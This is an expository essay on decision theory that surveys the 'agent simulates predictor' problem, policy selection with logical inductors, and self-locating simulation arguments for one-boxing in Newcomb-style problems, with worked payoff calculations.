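Vladimir Nesov suggested that the agent should decide early, using a small part of its computing power, so that a weak predictor can follow its reasoning. He also sketched a way to keep the agent from learning the forecast too soon. The predictor looks only for a proof that the agent will one-box. The agent spends a limited number of steps trying to prove that the predictor will forecast one-boxing, and takes both boxes if it finds a proof. Finding one would make the forecast wrong, so the agent never does so within those steps if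 both use sound proof systems. The agent therefore does not know the forecast while it considers what each act would lead to, and it may remain simple enough to predict. Nesov offered this as a possible approach and did not prove that it works.

An agent that tries to decide quickly may still be unable to. For the predictor that simulates for N steps, suppose N has d binary digits and no pattern that would allow a shorter description. The world program has to contain N, so a proof that quotes the world program has more than d symbols. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are 2^d strings of length d, and 2^d is greater than N. An agent that tries shorter strings first therefore uses more than N steps before it reaches the proof it needs. This obstacle disappears when N is enormous but has a short description, such as 10^(10^1000), provided the agent also reasons about its own running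 time.

It is also hard for the agent to recognise when to stop. A commenter on *Predictable Exploration*, an earlier post by Demski, considers an agent that reasons in PA and a predictor that searches PA+1 for a proof of one-boxing. If the agent stops very early, it can prove, without trusting PA+1, that one-boxing would leave a trace short enough for the predictor to find, and so would lead the predictor to fill the box. But an agent built to always stop early would do badly on problems that reward longer thought. To decide case by case when to stop, it would have to reach a point early enough that the predictor could still prove its choice, yet late enough for the agent to have established that the predictor makes no mistakes within its limit. The commenter thinks such a point is very unlikely to exist, because of the bounded version of Löb's theorem.

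### Choosing a policy early

Demski was more hopeful about agents that use probabilities. A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes longer. Its probabilities are like prices in a market where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Roughly, the prices must prevent any efficient trading strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

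A logical inductor can learn from experience to trust a system whose soundness it cannot prove. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) points out that the difference between stronger axioms and more computing power therefore mostly disappears. The weak predictor can be a logical inductor that has run for less time than the agent's own inductor.

Better probabilities are not enough. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that can take $5 or $10 and gets a large reward if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The agent learns the value of each act partly by trying acts on rare occasions that the predictor cannot foresee. Suppose the reward is $100. An agent that nearly always takes the $5 gets $105, or $110 when it unexpectedly takes the $10. An agent that nearly always takes the $10 gets $10, or $5 when it unexpectedly takes the $5. Taking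 the $10 looks $5 better in both cases, so the agent settles on it and never gets the $100. Its experiments only show what happens when it surprises the predictor, so they don't show that it would get $105 by predictably taking the $5.

Demski's proposal divides the decision into two stages. An agent with n steps of computing time first runs its logical inductor for a much smaller number of steps, f(n), and chooses a policy, a program that turns the inductor's later beliefs into an action. It chooses the policy π that maximises

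E_f(n)(U | the agent adopts π)

where E_f(n) is the expected value according to the early beliefs. It then runs the inductor for the full n steps and acts as the policy directs.

If f(n) is small enough, the predictor can run the stage that selects the policy and base its forecast on the result. The early inductor has not yet determined the forecast, so it can associate predictable one-boxing with a full box. The best policy depends on how the predictor uses its forecast. Demski considers a predictor that fills the box if it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%. The agent then does best to one-box with a probability just over 95%, which earns about $1,000,050 on average under the usual payoffs. If the predictor instead puts in money in proportion to the probability it gives one-boxing, the agent should always take one box.

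This restores the dependence by bringing back some simulation. The predictor runs the early stage that fixes how the agent will use the results of its later computation, though not the later computation itself. It therefore contains an instance of the part of the agent that makes the relevant choice, even if causal structure is the test for what counts as an instance.

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because the agent's behavior depends on f, which the theory doesn't determine. With f(n) = log₂ n, an agent with 2^1000 steps available would commit to a policy after only 1,000, when its beliefs might still be absurd. If f grows faster, the agent may already know the forecast when it chooses its policy. Adding further stages, each choosing how to use the next, moves the problem to the earliest stage. A commenter proposed that the agent look for such problems at the very beginning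 and decide immediately, but Demski replied that its initial beliefs would be too poor to detect them.

In another of Demski's examples, a creator runs an agent only if the agent's code shows that it will plant flowers. The agent would prefer not to plant, but it would rather plant than never exist. Once it knows that it exists, it has no further reason to plant. Policy selection works if the agent commits to planting before it can infer that it exists, but that may be impossible if it already knows this from its axioms or senses.

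Policy selection also seems to fail a version of the Troll Bridge problem in which the troll punishes crossings made as random experiments. No matter how slowly f grows, the early stage eventually becomes powerful enough to find the argument against crossing. Demski only sketched a proof, and one commenter doubted it.

### Thinking less as moving first

These proposals suggest ordering decisions in "logical time" rather than clock time. A decision that takes little computation comes early, and one that takes more can respond to it. According to a comment on *Predictable Exploration*, an agent places itself "upstream of more things" by thinking less before it decides. An agent can also decide early and choose to leave part of the decision until later, but once it has thought for a long time, it cannot choose to have decided earlier.

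On this view, the weak predictor moves first, and the agent makes the best reply to a move it already knows. Policy selection lets the agent move before the predictor. According to another comment on the post, the chicken rule has a related drawback. By making its action hard to prove, an agent blocks predictions that might harm it, but it also blocks useful ones. For example, a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma could no longer use a short argument to foresee cooperation.

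When there are two agents, both may want to be first. Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, believes Drescher distilled his problem from a bargaining game. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* also describes this game. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A human plays against an updateless agent that can simulate the human perfectly. The human knows little about the agent except that it predicts well, so the human writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1. The agent does so, and the human gets $9 while the agent gets $1, even though the human is the weaker reasoner.

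But if both players reason like the human, their numbers add up to 18 and neither gets anything. Thinking less is an advantage only when the other player thinks more and gives way. Once both players know this, each has a reason to commit before it understands the situation.

Whether the predictor or the agent comes first is also less clear for proof-based predictors than for logical inductors. In the ZFC case, P does far less computation than the agent, so it seems to come first. But P's argument relies on PA being sound, which the agent cannot prove however long it searches. The agent can reproduce every step of P's search but cannot accept P's conclusion, so its reasoning doesn't simply extend P's.

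### Whether the problem is fair

No decision theory can do well in every problem, since a problem might punish every agent that doesn't choose the first option in alphabetical order. Yudkowsky and Soares consider Newcomb's problem fair because the payoff depends only on what the agent decides, not on how it decides. Chris Leong, in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, asks whether the same defence works here. The predictor can foresee an agent's choice only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough, so the payoff seems to depend on the algorithm too.

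Leong is right that two programs can make the same choice and receive different payoffs. If both programs one-box but only the first has a proof of this within N symbols, the predictor fills the box for the first and leaves it empty for the second. The PA agent's case is different, because it takes both boxes and the predictor correctly foresees this. The complaint of unfairness would fit better if the agent had taken one box and the predictor had failed to foresee it.

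In the same discussion, Slepnev said he had defined three classes of fair problem, all basically equivalent: games with a single player, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in the logic of provability. The "agent simulates predictor" problem fits none of them. He had found no suitable class for programs without oracles, and left the question open.

Wei Dai used a different criterion and counted a problem as fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, as the bargaining game does. He also saw no reason to exclude a problem that some decision theory might solve without doing worse elsewhere. If one theory did well on problems of this kind and another did well on the rest, an agent could identify which kind it faced and use the matching theory. That would work only if the agent could identify the problem with little computation, because an agent that had to run the predictor first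 would already know what was in the box.

Another participant argued that the problem is fair if the predictor is a logical inductor facing a long series of similar cases. In each later case, both sides have enough computing power to work out what happened in all the earlier ones. The predictor eventually learns the agent's policy from this record, regardless of its source code, so only the policy matters.

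If the earlier cases really happened, even a causal decision theorist has a reason to take one box, because doing so now makes the predictor more likely to fill later boxes. That reason doesn't apply in the last case of the series. But the earlier cases may instead be smaller problems that the predictor has only calculated. The agent's present choice then has no effect on the record, and one-boxing again needs a justification that doesn't rely on its effects.

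## Whether the agent should think it may be the prediction

If the predictor simulates the agent, a causal decision theorist can defend one-boxing by its effects, even in a single game. An agent that can't tell whether it is the simulation or the real agent may be the simulation, in which case its choice determines whether the predictor fills the box.

Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. If it is the simulation, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 more than two-boxing. If it is the real agent, the contents of the box can no longer change, so one-boxing is worth $1,000 less. The overall advantage of one-boxing is

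½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

The probability of being the simulation doesn't have to be anywhere near ½. One-boxing is better whenever that probability is above 1/1,001.

Cooper and colleagues cite versions of this argument by Aaronson (2005) and the statistician Radford Neal (2006). A later forum post, *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, sets out two assumptions behind it. The first is that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a simulator. This is close to Aaronson's claim about copies, and it need not hold for a predictor that works by proof. The second is that a simulated agent cares how much the real one receives. The post concedes that this may be a weak point, since an agent that cares only about its own winnings has no reason to fill a box it will never open.

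A commenter on the post objected that causal decision theory doesn't allow a choice to affect an earlier prediction. The reply was that every cause here comes before its effect. The simulated agent chooses, the predictor fills the box, and then the real agent chooses. The two agents make separate decisions, and the only unusual feature is that neither knows which one it is. Milder ignorance of this kind is common. For example, someone might know they are descended from a famous person but not whether they are a grandchild or a great-grandchild.

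The argument fails if the agent can tell whether it is the prediction. Cooper and colleagues mention a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins who wear shoes of different colours. The twins still reason alike, but each can see from its shoes that it isn't the other, so neither has a causal reason to cooperate.

### Halfers and thirders

The probability of being a simulation is harder to settle when the predictor makes mistakes. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time, so one-boxing yields $750,000 on average and two-boxing yields $251,000. The predictor can reach this accuracy by tossing a coin. It fills the box with probability ½ if the coin lands heads; otherwise, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes.

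The agent now chooses once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure. In it, a coin toss determines whether a person wakes once or twice, with no memory of any earlier waking. Philosophers disagree about what probability the person should assign to tails on waking.

- Halfers hold that waking is no evidence about the coin, so tails still has probability ½. Half of this goes to being the simulation, which therefore has probability ¼.
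- Thirders give equal probability to the three situations the agent might be in, so being the simulation has probability ⅓.

Both the halfer and the thirder should one-box here. The halfer calculates an advantage of $249,250 and the thirder an advantage of about $332,667. Only the thirder's figure matches the average payoffs, which are $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing. The agent makes 1.5 choices on average, counting simulated ones, and 1.5 times the thirder's figure is $499,000, the difference between those payoffs.

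Halfers and thirders would make different choices if the predictor were much weaker. Suppose it simulates the agent with probability s and otherwise fills the box at random, so that its accuracy is (1 + s)/2. One-boxing has the higher average payoff when s is above 0.001, which corresponds to the 50.05% accuracy that Lewis calculated. The thirder one-boxes above that same threshold, but the halfer one-boxes only when s is above about 0.002. Between these two values, the halfer two-boxes even though one-boxing would pay more on average.

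Thirding has this advantage in general. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor 2016) is about agents that can't remember their earlier choices and so follow the same policy each time. The self-indication assumption (SIA) is a general form of thirding that weights each situation by how often the agent can expect to be in it. Taylor proves that any policy that is best to adopt in advance is ratifiable, meaning that a causal decision theorist who uses these weights will have no reason to depart from it when the time comes to choose. Cooper and colleagues credit the result to a 1997 paper by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein.

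A ratifiable policy isn't always the best one, though. Suppose the predictor runs two simulations and fills the box only if both simulated agents one-box. An agent that expects to two-box reasons that if it is in one of the simulations, the agent in the other will two-box anyway, so nothing it does can fill the box. If it is the real agent, two-boxing gains $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore ratifiable, even though one-boxing would have paid $1,000,000.

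### Identifying with something that isn't a simulation

Taylor's result assumes that the predictor runs a copy of the agent. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps think it might be the prediction even when the predictor doesn't run a simulation. They reason that what an agent identifies with might depend only on how those things behave. If the agent is sure that something will act exactly as it does, perhaps it should treat that thing as an exact copy of itself. In a comment on Taylor's post, Oesterheld proposed a similar rule, that an agent identifies with every object perfectly correlated with it.

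It is hard to believe that the agent could literally be the prediction when the prediction is a short proof. An agent in front of the boxes sees them and thinks about what to do. A five-line proof about the agent has no step that corresponds to seeing or hesitating, so an agent that notices itself hesitating has good evidence that it isn't the proof.

The rule also applies to much more than proofs. If every Scot one-boxed and nobody else did, a register entry for nationality would match the agent's choice perfectly, and the agent would have to consider whether it was that entry. Cooper and colleagues deliberately leave open how a prediction comes to depend on the agent's policy. They judge policies as an evidential theorist would, and note that by this standard one-boxing is best even if the predictor only examined the agent's genes. Their approach therefore treats a proof and a gene alike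 if both are equally good evidence of what the agent will do, whereas functional decision theory is meant to distinguish them.

The belief is easier to accept as a way of calculating. The same 75% predictor could instead have always simulated the agent and then predicted the opposite of the simulation's choice one time in four. A thirder would then have a probability of ½ of being the simulation, instead of ⅓. One-boxing as the simulation would raise the chance of a full box from ¼ to ¾, so its overall advantage would be ½ × $500,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $249,500. The agent chooses twice in this model, and 2 × $249,500 is again $499,000. If the predictor never ran a simulation, no fact determines which of these probabilities is correct, but both lead to the same choice.

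### Which predictors could be simulators

To find out how far this method extends, Cooper and colleagues describe each predictor by a dependence function F. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor predicts one-boxing with probability F(p). A predictor that runs one faithful simulation has F(p) = p. The 75% predictor has F(p) = ¼ + p/2, however it works. They then ask which dependence functions a predictor could produce by running some number of simulations and applying a rule to the results.

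Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora has to choose twice, and a drug makes her forget the first occasion. Her choices count as cooperation only if she cooperates both times, in which case Dorothea gains 3. Dorothea's own cooperation always costs her 2. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she believes that Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

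F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Dorothea can model her sister Theodora as if Theodora ran simulations of her, though Theodora is a person and nobody supposes she really does. In this model, Theodora simulates Dorothea three times on each occasion, then does what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. The probability that at least two of the three simulations cooperate is 3p² − 2p³, so Theodora cooperates with probability 1/6 + (4/6)(3p² − 2p³), which is F(p).

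There are now six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so as a thirder, Dorothea gives probability 6/7 to being a simulation. If she is one, her choice makes a difference only when the other two simulations on that occasion disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then raises Theodora's chance of cooperating on that occasion from 1/6 to 5/6, and this helps Dorothea only if Theodora also cooperates on the other occasion. The overall advantage of cooperating is

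(6/7) × 3 × F(p) × (2/3) × 2p(1 − p) − (1/7) × 2

A policy that mixes the two acts is ratifiable when this is zero. The table shows Dorothea's average payoff under the policies that matter.

| Probability of cooperating | Average payoff | Ratifiable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

The best policy, 0.88, is ratifiable, as the theory implies, but so is the worst, 0.36. At the bottom of the payoff curve, a small change in either direction makes almost no difference to the payoff, so Dorothea sees no reason to make one.

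Cooper and colleagues prove that, when there are two acts, simulations can reproduce F exactly if and only if F is constant at 0 or 1, or is a polynomial that lies strictly between 0 and 1 whenever p does. The function 4p(1 − p) fails this test because it equals 1 when p is ½, so the predictor would have to predict one-boxing with certainty if the agent tossed a fair coin. But however many simulations the predictor ran, they might all two-box. It would then have the same evidence as if it faced an agent that always two-boxes, for which F requires it to predict two-boxing.

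Simulations can still approximate any continuous function F. The predictor runs many simulations, calculates the fraction that one-boxed, and applies F to that fraction. As the number of simulations grows, the best policies for the approximate problems approach the best policies for the original one. This covers non-polynomial functions such as √(0.8p + 0.1), which appears in a second version of the twins' problem.

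### A rule that needs no simulations

Cooper and colleagues also give a rule that skips the imaginary simulations, which they call Generalised Generalised Thirding. It requires F to be differentiable, meaning that its graph has a definite slope at every point. In Newcomb's problem, the rule gives the prediction a weight ρ (rho), relative to a weight of 1 for the real agent. The agent supposes that if it is the prediction, its one-boxing would lead the predictor to predict one-boxing with probability t₁, and its two-boxing would do so with probability t₂. These numbers must satisfy

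p·t₁ + (1 − p)·t₂ = F(p)

ρ(t₁ − t₂) = F′(p)

where F′(p) is the slope of F at the policy the agent expects to follow. The first equation makes the agent's suppositions agree with F on average. The second makes them reflect how the prediction would change if the agent changed its policy slightly. The agent then has a probability of ρ/(1 + ρ) of being the prediction, and the advantage of one-boxing works out as

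($1,000,000 × F′(p) − $1,000) / (1 + ρ)

One-boxing is therefore better exactly when the slope is above 1/1,000, where the slope measures how steeply the prediction responds to the agent's policy. Many values of ρ satisfy the equations and give different probabilities that the agent is the prediction, but the choice among them doesn't affect which act is better.

Cooper and colleagues prove that the best policy is always ratifiable under this rule if F is differentiable. When simulations can reproduce F, the same policies are ratifiable under this rule as under the simulation model.

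### Sampling an act and proving it

Cooper and colleagues do not discuss proof searches, so the dependence function given below for a proof search is an inference from their definitions.

Suppose the agent is a program whose choice can depend on a string of random bits, and that it one-boxes with probability p. A simulator samples the agent's behaviour by running the program with its own random bits, and fills the box if that run one-boxes. The probability that it fills the box, F(p), is therefore p. A proof-based predictor fills the box only if it proves that the agent one-boxes. If even one string leads to two-boxing, a sound formal system cannot prove that the agent one-boxes, so F(p) = 0 for every p below 1. At p = 1, F jumps to 1 if a proof exists within the predictor's limit.

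Suppose an agent one-boxes with probability 0.99. Against the simulator, it earns $990,010 on average. The proof-based predictor always leaves the box empty, so the agent gets $1,000 when it two-boxes and nothing otherwise, for an average of $10.

The jump comes from requiring a proof that the agent one-boxes. A predictor could instead prove the exact probability that the agent one-boxes, such as 0.99, and fill the box with that probability, which would give F(p) = p without sampling. Or it could require a proof that the probability is at least 0.95, which would move the jump to 0.95.

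The slope rule does not fully cover a function that jumps at p = 1. The slope is 0 for every p below 1, so the rule favours two-boxing there, but at p = 1 the slope is undefined. A predictor that runs 1,000 simulations and fills the box only if all of them one-box approximates this jump, with F(p) = p^1000. The slope is above 1/1,000 only if p is above about 0.986, so an agent that expects to one-box with probability 0.99 has a causal reason to one-box for certain, while an agent that expects to with probability 0.98 has a reason to two-box. With more simulations, the threshold moves closer to 1. The self-locating argument therefore persuades any agent that faces a single simulation, but against a predictor that demands something close to proof, the slope rule favours one-boxing only for agents that are already almost certain to one-box.

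Cooper and colleagues prove that for some problems with jumps, every reasonable theory of self-locating belief fails. In their example, a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if it foresees any chance that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0 and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink, but suppose the agent expects to follow it. If the agent is the prediction, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink the wine. If it is the real agent, the wine is safe, and drinking is better. So under causal decision theory, it should drink. The proof assumes only that the agent gives some probability to being an exact copy of itself that might exist, thinks its choice makes such a copy's matching choice more likely, and gives no probability to situations that can't occur.

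This result doesn't carry over to Newcomb's problem, even though the proof-based predictor's function has the same kind of jump. An agent that is certain to one-box will open the opaque box, so the prediction always matters to it. One-boxing is ratifiable if the agent gives a probability above 1/1,001 to being the prediction and supposes that the prediction would match its act. These beliefs meet all of the proof's conditions, but there is no general reason to suppose that the prediction would match, because the function has no slope at the jump from which to derive this.

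For predictors that can read the agent's probabilities from its source code, Cooper and colleagues reject the shortcut of applying F to the act itself, as if each act were the agent's whole policy. The shortcut would give the right answer in Newcomb's problem, since F(1) = 1 and F(0) = 0. In their counterexample, the agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, and the predictor tends to put $3 in the box it expects the agent to leave. The best policy is to take a box about 5% of the time and to favour one of the two boxes. An agent with this policy that followed the shortcut would always take the box it favours less.

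### Influence on one event or on both

Arguments from self-locating belief and from logical dependence can both support one-boxing, but they differ on what the agent influences. As Cooper and colleagues point out, the agent in the simulation argument controls either its physical choice or the prediction, but never both. On the logical view, the agent chooses its algorithm's output, which determines both. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing is therefore better by $499,500 on the first view, if the agent gives equal credence to being the simulation and being the physical agent, and by $999,000 on the second.

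The two views can also recommend different actions. When the predictor runs two simulations and provides the million only if both one-box, there are three choices, the agent's own and the two simulated ones. An agent that expects to two-box sees no benefit in changing one of them while holding the other two fixed. If it considers changing all three together, it sees that one-boxing would bring the million. In the wine case, an agent that considers its choice and the prediction together sees that if it drank, the predictor would have poisoned the bottle, so it doesn't drink.

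Deterministic programs raise a further difficulty for self-locating belief, because Cooper and colleagues assume that the agent and its simulations randomise independently. They show why this matters with a simpler game, in which each of two boxes costs $1 and the predictor runs one simulation and puts $3 in a box that the simulation didn't take. If the agent and the simulation can randomise separately, choosing a box by coin toss earns 50 cents on average. If they always make the same choice, any box the agent takes is empty, so the best policy is to take neither. Yet whatever the agent believes about the simulation, at least one box has an even chance or better of containing $3, so a causal decision theorist who might be the real agent wants to take a box. A predictor that proves which box a deterministic program will take puts the program in the same position. On the logical view, whichever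 box the program took would be empty, so it takes neither.

Taylor didn't know how to extend the self-locating approach to problems like "agent simulates predictor", and it is hard to see how it would help there. The PA agent has already traced the predictor's search and knows that the box is empty. It would have to set aside a theorem it has proved to think that it might be the prediction and might still fill the box.

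The simulation argument was appealing because it needed only ordinary causation and some uncertainty about who one is. A simulated run is a physical event, and one can imagine it ending in two-boxing and the predictor then leaving the box empty. But changing the last line of a proof of one-boxing to "two boxes" would normally make the proof invalid, and the predictor would reject it and keep searching. To imagine the predictor finding a valid proof of two-boxing, one has to suppose that the agent's code returns something it doesn't return. An agent that identifies with a proof must therefore make the same kind of impossible supposition that Schwarz objected to in functional decision theory.
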